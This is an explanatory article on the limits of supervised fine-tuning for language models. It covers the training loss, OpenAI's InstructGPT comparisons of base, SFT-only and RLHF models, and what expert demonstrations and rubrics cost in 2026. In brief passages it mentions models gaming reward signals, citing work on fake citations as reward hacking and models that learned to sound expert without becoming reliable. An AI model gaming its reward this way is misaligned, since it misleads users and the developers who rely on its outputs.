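# Limits of supervised fine-tuning for language models: costly demonstrations, likelihood training and unwanted style, bias and harm

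## What supervised fine-tuning is and what is said against it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one stage in turning a language model into an assistant. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text of every kind, collect prompts with example answers, and train the model further to reproduce those answers. Most commercial chatbots have been through this stage. Courses and textbooks usually teach SFT together with its shortcomings: good example answers are expensive, predicting the next word is a poor goal when many answers would be acceptable, and the resulting model may still be biased, harmful, wordy or stiff.

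### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large amount of text. *Motif 3* (2026), a model from Motif Technologies, was pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", its base version might add "(2 points)", as if the question came from an exam. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reprints a similar failure, in which a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced only another request, about gravity.

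The next stage, SFT, trains the model on pairs of a prompt and an example answer. The answer is called a demonstration, whether a person or another model wrote it. The model's behaviour can change quickly. An exercise in the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, trains a base model with a billion parameters on human-written demonstrations. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

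Two kinds of training usually follow supervised fine-tuning. The first, preference training, uses comparisons, which are judgements of which of two or more answers to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The second kind of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems, and rewards correct ones.

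### What the training rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it will write a given answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each taken in the light of the prompt and the tokens before it. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out the step from there to the SFT loss, the number that training tries to make small. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a quantity to raise into one to lower:

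loss = − Σ log p(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a demonstration probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The product is 0.1, and the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30 with natural logarithms. The tokens contribute 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the least probable one accounts for more than half of the loss. Training adjusts the parameters to raise all three probabilities, and a model that gave each token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Choosing parameters to make the training texts as probable as possible is called likelihood training, and is equivalent to minimising what machine-learning papers call the cross-entropy loss.

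Pretraining uses this loss too, but SFT applies it to different text and normally to only part of that text. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as the AI company Cohere did for *Command A* (2025), so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users will ask. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), only 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens in the SFT data counted toward the loss. The rest were user turns, system messages and the output of software tools. Developers also update the model in smaller steps during SFT. According to the RLHF Book, the peak learning rate for the open model OLMo 2 was thirty times lower in SFT than in pretraining.

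SFT trains on answers that already exist in a dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows that SFT pushes the parameters in the same direction as reinforcement learning would with a particular reward: 1/p for the demonstration, where p is the model's current probability of writing it, and zero for any answer that differs by even one token, however good. In practice SFT is less harsh than this reward suggests, because all answers share one set of parameters, and raising the probability of one tends to raise that of similar ones. But the loss itself does not distinguish good alternatives from bad ones.

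### The complaints

Yang (2026), in *Post-training*, a lecture for Stanford's natural language processing course CS224N, starts with a limitation described on the slide as obvious, which is that ground-truth answers are expensive to collect. A subtler limitation is that open-ended creative tasks, such as writing a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no right answer. Another is that likelihood training penalises all token-level mistakes equally, although some are worse than others. In the slide's example, "Avatar is a fantasy TV show", replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" would be a near miss, while "musical" would be badly wrong, but the loss depends only on the probability given to "fantasy". This matters wherever one wrong word can make an answer false.

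The spring 2024 version of the lecture, Sharma's *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and DPO/RLHF*, adds that humans generate suboptimal answers. CSET argues that a model that learns by imitation can match the people it imitates but not exceed them, and that it also picks up their frequent errors. CSET also notes that standard SFT gives developers no way to train a model away from especially bad outputs, since every example is something to copy. Jiang and colleagues add a problem familiar from robotics and other fields that train by imitation. During SFT the model always predicts from the demonstration's earlier words, but in use it continues from its own. An early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the training set, where further errors become more likely.

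In the Stanford lectures, the list ends with the question of whether one could train for human preferences directly, which introduces the next topic, RLHF. The argument is based on the form of the method, and the slide cites no experiment for it. The complaint about cost is also a little at odds with two lessons from earlier work that Yang's lecture presents just before it, that language models can write the demonstrations themselves and that a model may not need many of them.

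The remaining complaint is that a model that has had SFT but no later training on preferences or rewards (an SFT-only model) can still be biased, harmful, wordy or over-formal. Jurafsky and Martin justify preference training after SFT by citing unsafe and toxic outputs, false statements, and correct answers that could be more helpful. The evidence on bias and safety is mixed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which SFT suppressed toxic output and reduced social bias, and others in which it weakened existing safeguards or left the model more biased than the base model. This disagreement suggests that the effects of SFT depend a good deal on which examples the developers used.

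### SFT in 2026

Developers still use SFT despite these criticisms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, treats SFT followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as the standard recipe. (In on-policy distillation, a model writes answers and is corrected token by token using a teacher model's probabilities.) The DeepSeek team made no substantial changes to the algorithms and credit essentially all of their gains to better synthesised data and training environments. For *Motif 3*, the developers made a general SFT model, trained six specialist copies of it with reinforcement learning and a seventh with more SFT, then distilled all seven into one model.

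SFT is rarely the last stage of training, and some models go through it twice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's training as SFT, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of each. The second round of SFT used the best outputs of the model from the first round of reinforcement learning as demonstrations.

The source of the demonstrations has changed as well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by people. Modern systems often train on millions that mix human writing with synthetic data (text produced by a model), according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Chang and colleagues used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Many of the answers in those datasets came from other assistants, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

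Their recipe has eight stages, starting with SFT and ending with RLHF, and Chang and colleagues insist that SFT is more than a warm-up. Their results support this for mathematics. After SFT alone, the model scored 90.8% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 84.2% for the finished assistant released by the base model's developer. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it scored 68.2% against the assistant's 73.9%, and the first round of reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap. In creative writing, a kind of task with no right answer according to the Stanford list, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0% in the final RLHF stage.

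The 38.6% comes from a model that had already been through SFT and six rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instructions and tool use. Any of those rounds could have made its stories worse, so the figure doesn't show how well a model writes creatively after SFT alone.

### Which stage to blame

The same difficulty affects most criticisms of SFT. People notice that a finished assistant is long-winded or prejudiced and blame the stage that taught it to answer. Testing this claim requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from just after SFT. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) points out that companies with closed models do not release these checkpoints. In most cases they do not offer the base model either. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that, for such models, there is no way to separate the effect of later training from the effect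 of looking at a different model.

The term "instruction tuning" is ambiguous. Many authors, including Jurafsky and Martin, use it as another term for SFT, but a model that a developer labels "Instruct" is usually instruction-tuned in a wider sense. It is a finished assistant that has also been through preference training or reinforcement learning.

Researchers therefore rely heavily on a few open families, chiefly Tülu 3 and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, which include a checkpoint for each stage. For example, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how two versions of Tülu 3 replied when asked what that method is. The SFT-only version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version further trained with DPO covered similar ground at much greater length, with a numbered list of five points, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. This is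 only one prompt, but it shows that an assistant's wordiness need not come from SFT.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 recalled information from the prompt after each training stage. The base model failed 194 times in 400, the SFT checkpoint 58 times, and the two later checkpoints 49 and 48 times. Nearly all of the improvement came with SFT. This doesn't show that likelihood training caused the improvement, because each stage changes the data along with the objective, and the researchers warn against reading the comparison that way.

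Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced, which makes its own effect hard to isolate. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five routes: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. This helps separate the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning, but all five routes begin with SFT, so none shows what the model would be like without it. The Olmo 3 family allows part of that comparison, since six of the 13 checkpoints in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. However, results from one family may not carry over to another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the effect of a given stage varied with the training recipe and the size of the model. Many developers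 also now interleave the stages so closely that no checkpoint shows the effect of SFT alone.

An SFT-only model trained on synthetic demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS may copy habits that those models acquired through reinforcement learning. A checkpoint can then show that a fault arose during SFT, but not whether the training objective or the demonstrations caused it. To find out, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other fixed.

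## InstructGPT: a model trained on hired writers' answers

The usual evidence that SFT alone is not enough comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers from hired writers, then trained it further with RLHF to produce the InstructGPT models. They also ran the SFT-only model through the same tests, so human judges could compare base, SFT-only and RLHF models of the same size.

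The method came from an earlier OpenAI study of Reddit summaries, but the new project covered almost anything OpenAI's customers might ask for. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so OpenAI first had contractors write both the prompts and the answers. It trained an assistant on those demonstrations alone, released it for testing in early 2021, and collected customers' prompts, which supplied most of the material for the later stages.

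### The contractors and what they wrote

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and answered prompts that called for tact. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of about 6 out of 7 on the written answers. Of the 19 contractors who later filled in an anonymous survey, most were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

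The amount OpenAI paid its labellers is unknown. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in a checklist attached to the conference version of the paper that they did not report the hourly wage or the total spent, although 17 of the 19 labellers who answered a survey agreed that the pay was fair. The paper does report the computing used for the largest model. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, RLHF took 60 and the original pretraining of GPT-3 took 3,640 (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Computing was therefore a small part of the cost of SFT, and any large expense was for people's time.

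The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts and customers wrote the other 1,430. Several prompts could share one instruction. A contractor might write an instruction, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, with several worked examples, and the researchers would build several prompts from it by varying which examples they included.

The demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of demonstrations gives about 620,000 tokens, including those held back for validation. By comparison, Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe computed its SFT loss on 27 billion tokens.

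Some of the published demonstrations contain small errors. For one, the contractor had to find evidence of a negative trend in a news story about unemployment. In the story, weekly claims rose from 866,000 to 870,000, but the contractor wrote 860,000 for the first figure. Another demonstration misspells Ruth Bader Ginsburg's name. SFT would train a model to reproduce these errors along with the rest of each answer.

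### From rankings to a reward

In the next stage, contractors judged answers instead of writing them. For each prompt, they rated four to nine outputs, mostly from SFT models, on a scale from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. OpenAI collected rankings for 33,207 training prompts, four-fifths of them from customers.

A contractor who writes a demonstration produces one text, while one who ranks K outputs produces K(K−1)/2 comparisons, because the ranking shows which output the contractor preferred in every pair. Ranking four outputs gives 6 comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The whole training set contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties, which the researchers dropped.

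This difference is smaller than it looks, because comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about as much as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers, even though it yields 36 comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. Processing all the comparisons from each prompt together solved the problem. A demonstration, meanwhile, gives the model a separate target at every token. Without figures for wages or spending, the number of comparisons isn't enough to determine which kind of data was cheaper.

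The reward model assigns a number to each answer. For each comparison, its training minimises

loss = − log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer)

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. This is also a cross-entropy loss, like the one in SFT. The reward model learns by likelihood training too, but it learns to predict which answer a person would choose rather than which word a person would write.

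The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,144 customer prompts that had no human labels. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from the supervised model it started from. For the main InstructGPT models, the researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's pretraining text, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and translation.

### How people rated the models

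Contractors compared how the models answered prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. GPT-3 did worst. GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt did better, the SFT-only model did better again, and the RLHF models did best. InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters won 73.4% of comparisons against the baseline, an SFT-only model of the same size, and 85% against plain GPT-3. Even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 with 175 billion.

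SFT's advantage over good prompting is less clear than the ranking suggests. The prompt came from a contest in which two of the authors each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with the winning prompt 71 ± 4% of the time and beat the SFT-only model 73.4 ± 2% of the time. By this indirect comparison, fine-tuning on thousands of demonstrations did no better than using a prompt that came from two hours of work.

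Ouyang and colleagues also tested different examples with the same training objective. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language-processing datasets into instructions with answers. The resulting models did much worse than the SFT model trained on contractors' answers, although the paper describes them as "slightly worse". The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model and the T0 model won 26.8%, so both lost to it by about as much as the SFT model lost to InstructGPT. Each was trained on 896,000 examples, about seventy times as many as the contractors' set contained.

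All three models learned by likelihood training, so the examples are the most likely reason for the gap. The public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The contractors' tasks were also closer to the test, so the result does not show that their answers were better than those in the public datasets. InstructGPT's lead author, Long Ouyang, similarly suspected that the variety of customers' uses explained the model's ability to follow instructions in other languages and do simple coding tasks, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, an article for Scale AI (Andresen, 2022).

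The step from SFT to RLHF is harder to interpret because more than the training objective changed. Only 11% of the SFT prompts came from customers, compared with 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those in the final stage. The test prompts also came from customers, so InstructGPT was trained on many more requests like those in the test. It also started from a different supervised model, which was trained for two passes through the demonstrations with some pretraining text mixed in, whereas the SFT-only model was trained for sixteen. A fairer test of the objective would have included an SFT model trained on tens of thousands of demonstrations for customers' prompts. The 73.4% win rate measures the combined effect of more data, more suitable prompts and a different objective.

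Bias among the raters is less of a concern. The contractors who produced the training data also did most of the rating, so they might have favoured a model trained on their own preferences, but a group who had produced none of the data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

The models that customers used were trained by a slightly different method, according to a footnote in OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. OpenAI's later documentation described that method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI thus used human ratings to select which answers the models should copy, not as a reward for reinforcement learning.

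### Sixteen passes through the demonstrations

During SFT, the researchers also tracked the model's loss on 1,653 demonstrations kept out of training, which measures how well it predicts answers it has not seen. This validation loss began to worsen after one epoch (one pass through the training data), which is normally a sign to stop. The researchers trained for 16 epochs because further training raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, which had predicted human preferences better than validation loss.

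A model can get worse at predicting answers without getting worse at writing them. Suppose an answer can open with either of two equally good words, and contractors use each half of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that word either way. Further training might raise the probability of one word to 0.95 and lower the other to 0.05. The loss is then 0.05 for half of the held-out answers and 3.00 for the rest, an average of 1.52. The loss has more than doubled, yet every answer the model writes still opens well. Ouyang and colleagues did not investigate whether this was the cause, but it fits the results of their bias tests, in which the SFT-only model was more certain of its choices than GPT-3.

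The likelihood of held-out demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to which model people will prefer, and a developer who relied on it would have stopped training too early. The result is weaker evidence against likelihood as a training objective, because all 16 epochs were likelihood training and they made people like the model better. The reward model also had an advantage as a measure of quality, since it was trained on rankings by the same group of contractors.

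### Toxicity, truth and bias before RLHF

The study's best-known findings on harm compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT. The full paper's appendix and the chart in OpenAI's announcement also include the SFT-only model. The table's first seven rows come from Ouyang and colleagues and cover the 175-billion-parameter models. The last two rows come from OpenAI and combine all three model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT-only | InstructGPT |
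|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no instruction (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Truthful answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Uncertainty between sentences differing by gender (maximum 1) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
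| Uncertainty between stereotyped and altered sentences (maximum 1) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.413 |
| Answers with invented facts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

For the toxicity test, each model continued 5,000 sentence openings, and an automatic scorer, the Perspective API, rated the results. The SFT-only model was less toxic than InstructGPT when the models had no special instruction, and about equally toxic when they were told to be respectful. Contractors who rated the outputs for 1,729 of the openings also found the SFT-only model the least toxic.

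But they liked its answers least and gave it the lowest score for continuity, which measures how plausibly the output continues the opening. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have produced very short or degenerate text. A continuation of a few words is less likely to contain an insult, and the model had learned from demonstrations mostly under 20 tokens long. Without measurements of output length, this explanation is plausible but not established. Either way, the low toxicity score does not show that SFT made the model considerate.

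The gap was widest when the prompt asked for offensive language. InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400, against 0.256 for the SFT-only model. InstructGPT followed instructions better in general, including this one. Contractors labelling the training data had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so their rankings could favour an answer that complied with a harmful request. Different labelling instructions might have changed the result even with the same algorithm.

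Short answers may also explain why the SFT-only model invented facts less often than InstructGPT. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, the SFT-only model invented material in 7.8% of cases and InstructGPT in 17.2%, or 21% according to the paper. InstructGPT did invent less than GPT-3, and RLHF is often credited with reducing invention, but the SFT-only model invented the least of the three on these tasks.

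On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the SFT-only model gave truthful answers much more often than GPT-3. But "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative was almost the same. When the prompt told the model to decline unless it was certain, 85.2% of its answers were truthful but only 20.6% were both truthful and informative, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from saying less. InstructGPT's advantage was real but smaller than the table suggests, because the automatic grader overstated the gains from RLHF. In OpenAI's announcement, the scores are 41.3% for InstructGPT, 20.6% for the SFT-only model and 22.4% for GPT-3.

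The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly the model divided its probability between the two sentences. Entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. An entropy of 0.735 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.503 to about 89 to 11. InstructGPT scored almost the same as GPT-3, and the researchers concluded that their models were no less biased.

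That conclusion was about models that had been through RLHF, so it counts no more against SFT than against RLHF. In the appendix, the SFT-only model had the lowest entropy of the three on both tests, which is evidence against SFT. But entropy measures how certain a model is, so a model that firmly preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype would also score as biased. The SFT-only model was trained for sixteen epochs, which could make a model more certain about almost everything, while InstructGPT's starting model was trained for only two. The tests therefore don't show whether SFT strengthened stereotypes, a question that later researchers have studied with better measures.

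### Hedging and disagreement

Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the remaining faults of InstructGPT. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that no one could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect the reward model partly caused these answers. They had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, so contractors may have ranked cautious answers higher, and the reward model would have learned to do the same.

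The published demonstrations also support this. Asked to use "serendipity" in a sentence, a contractor wrote a 14-word sentence. InstructGPT defined the word and then told a story about a job search, using 55 words in all. This long answer did not copy a long demonstration, though it is one of only five such examples, and the researchers did not print the SFT-only model's answer. In this study, the complaint about wordiness and hedging applies more to preference training than to SFT.

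Neither kind of data gave a definitive standard for a good answer, because the contractors often disagreed. Two of them chose the same answer in 72.6% of comparisons. Ties aside, even a perfect model of the group's preferences would therefore predict one contractor's choice only 73% to 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement all came from pairs that split opinion evenly or was spread equally over every pair. The reward model was right 72.4% of the time for contractors whose rankings it had trained on and 69.6% for others, so more comparisons from the same people could have improved its accuracy only by a limited amount.

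To save money, OpenAI collected most rankings from only one contractor each, so the training data seldom showed where contractors disagreed. Demonstrations show even less disagreement, because each gives one writer's answer and SFT trains the model to copy it even if other contractors would have preferred a different one.

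## What expert-written answers cost in 2026

Most of the demonstrations behind InstructGPT were a line or two long, and a careful graduate could probably have written one in a few minutes. By early 2025 OpenAI was buying much harder answers. One task was to survey laboratory methods for testing how variants in non-coding DNA affect gene expression, give the advantages and limits of each, and make a recommendation for a project with a budget under $50,000. According to The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer questions at this level. Each answer took about two hours, so it cost about $200 in wages.

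### Why the price rises as models improve

A demonstration helps only if it is better in some respect than what the model would have written. Many educated adults could write a better answer than GPT-3. To improve on a current model, the writer may need a doctorate or years in a profession, and experts like these expect to earn what their profession pays. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (September 2026) that Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who works for the data company Mercor, said his hourly rate there matched his medical salary. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said demand for experts was three to four times what the company could supply.

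Experts also spend longer looking for tasks the model cannot do. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Mercor's rival Surge AI, devises problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT answers them in half an hour. Dzieza (2026), in an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a linguist who was hired to find questions that a model got wrong and write grading criteria for them. He used to submit three or four sets of criteria a week. In late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers, even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. If his hours stayed the same, each set took three or four times as long.

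Both men were writing hard questions rather than example answers, but in either task a writer can teach a model little about a subject it already handles as well as the writer does. This limit doesn't apply when developers use demonstrations to teach a format, a tone or a rule about what to refuse, because the writer then only has to know the developer's guidelines.

Writing a demonstration is slow even for a contractor who knows the subject, because they have to compose a whole answer rather than rank finished ones. Thousands of answers by different people must also be consistent in length, tone and format, so other contractors review them.

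### Hourly pay

Developers usually hire these writers through intermediaries such as Mercor and Surge AI. Pay depends heavily on the profession. The table draws on Mercor's advertisements (as reported by Dagens PS), Dzieza's investigation and three other sources. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays reporting by Bloomberg, Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* is a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, and Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* is a guide for applicants.

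| Work | Hourly pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers | up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Doctors, at Mercor | $110–250 | September 2026 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Finance specialists, at Mercor | $60–180 | September 2026 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers, at Mercor | $60–150 | September 2026 | Dagens PS |
| Poets, at Mercor | up to $150 | January 2026 | Mint |
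| Software engineers | up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Video editors, at Mercor | up to $45 | January 2026 | Mint |
| Average AI trainer, all platforms | $31 | early 2026 | Mercor |
| Tagging Instagram videos, at Mercor | $16 | November 2025 | Dzieza |

Most of these are advertised rates, often the top of a range, and pay depends as much on the platform as on the profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, lists a median advertised rate of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. Surge's general workforce earns far less than its specialists. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an article for The Verge, puts pay on Surge's platform at around $30 an hour.

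Mercor's average hourly pay rose during 2026. In January its website listed an average of $86 and total payouts of about $2 million a day, as Fortune (2026) reported. By September the average was $111, and Foody put it at about $125. Part of the increase may come from a change in who Mercor hires, since hiring more doctors and fewer video taggers would raise the average even if no one's pay rose.

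By August Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Kelley's (2026) New York Times article *The work of helping AI destroy work*. That is about $133 each, little more than an hour's work at the average rate, so many of them must work only occasionally. In November Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor's network had more than five million experts. Most of them cannot be working at any given time.

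### What developers spend in total

Estimates of total spending are rough. Investors and industry insiders told Dzieza and Field that AI developers would spend more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, the vast majority of it from about five companies. The revenues of the best-known suppliers add up to much less. Scale AI reportedly expected $2 billion that year, and Surge AI had reportedly taken in more than $1 billion the year before. Financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. The $10 billion estimate is too high unless smaller suppliers and in-house teams account for the large difference.

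Figures for single companies are lower too. According to the news site ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and reinforcement-learning environments in 2025, and to raise that to $8 billion by 2030. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025.

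Mercor's accounts are easier to check. About two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), relaying The Information. A developer's bill is therefore about one and a half times the contractors' wages. In June 2026 revenue was running at $2 billion a year, which would mean about $3.7 million a day for contractors, close to the $4 million that Mercor reports. Sales have grown since then, and in November Foody reported $250 million for the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

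Whether this is a lot for a developer depends on the comparison. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, the computer scientist Daniel Kang estimated that human data for post-training costs more than the marginal computing. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people in the industry for an early 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, and found that computing costs far exceed spending on environments. They cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Both claims can be right, because Kang's estimate covers only the marginal cost of training, whereas the $19 billion covers all of the company's research and development.

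### One task, and an illustrative sum

A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya, a former journalist and content marketer, joined a Mercor project that already had hundreds of workers. For each task, a contractor spent several hours writing a prompt that someone might give a chatbot, the ideal response, and a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Other workers then reviewed the result. Katya never learned which company's model she was helping to train, because managers referred only to "the client".

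If an expert answer takes two hours to write and one to review, and the writer and reviewer both earn $105 an hour, a little below Mercor's September average, each demonstration costs $315. At that rate, 13,000 demonstrations, about as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, would cost about $4.1 million. This estimate is illustrative. The two hours of writing match what The Information reported about OpenAI's expert questions, but the hour of review is an assumption.

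The total depends on who writes the answers. It falls to $1.2 million at the general average wage of $31 an hour and rises to $9.8 million with doctors at $250 an hour. These sums cover only wages. If wages are two-thirds of the full cost, the $4.1 million total becomes about $6.1 million.

Few university groups could afford that, but it is about 0.03% of OpenAI's projected computing budget for research. Cost becomes a serious obstacle for the largest developers only when they want far more examples. At $315 each, the 9.01 million examples in Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe would cost $2.8 billion.

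### From example answers to grading criteria

Katya's ideal response could serve as a demonstration for SFT. Her checklist, which the industry calls a rubric, is more useful for reinforcement learning, in which a grader (often another model) scores the model's answers against the criteria. Dzieza and Field give an example from an OpenAI medical benchmark. When a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, the model earns credit for advising them to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

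Developers turned to rubrics after reinforcement learning made models much better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The quality of a legal brief or a consultant's report can't be checked this way, so developers pay lawyers and consultants to write rubrics listing what they would look for. Rating whole answers had proved too crude, because models learned to sound expert without becoming reliable.

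Rubrics can cost more than demonstrations. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. At the illustrative rate of $105 an hour, ten hours of work costs $1,050, more than three times the cost of the demonstration above. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a similar range for a reinforcement-learning task (a prompt and a way of grading the result): usually $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. Developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would cost $105 million in wages. However, a rubric can score any number of attempts, whereas a demonstration gives the model only one answer to copy.

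Experts still write answers. Dzieza found contractors producing "golden outputs" (ideal answers) and reasoning traces, in which the writer explains each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Mercor's job listing *JSON-fluent & Rubrics Expert* points generalists to work that includes writing prompts and reference answers, although the reference answers may be used for grading rather than SFT. Some of the environments also supply demonstrations, because a developer can collect a model's successful attempts and use them for SFT. This is practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer SFT because reinforcement learning is difficult to run at scale.

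The spending figures therefore cannot show how much developers pay for demonstrations. Even suppliers may not know, since the same environment can be used for SFT, reinforcement learning or testing. The hourly rates support the complaint that good demonstrations are expensive, but not that SFT is unusually expensive, because rubrics need the same experts and often more of their time. The Stanford lectures list the cost of answers among the reasons to go beyond SFT, but developers that have done so are now paying experts more.

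### Deadlines, cancelled projects and unpaid hours

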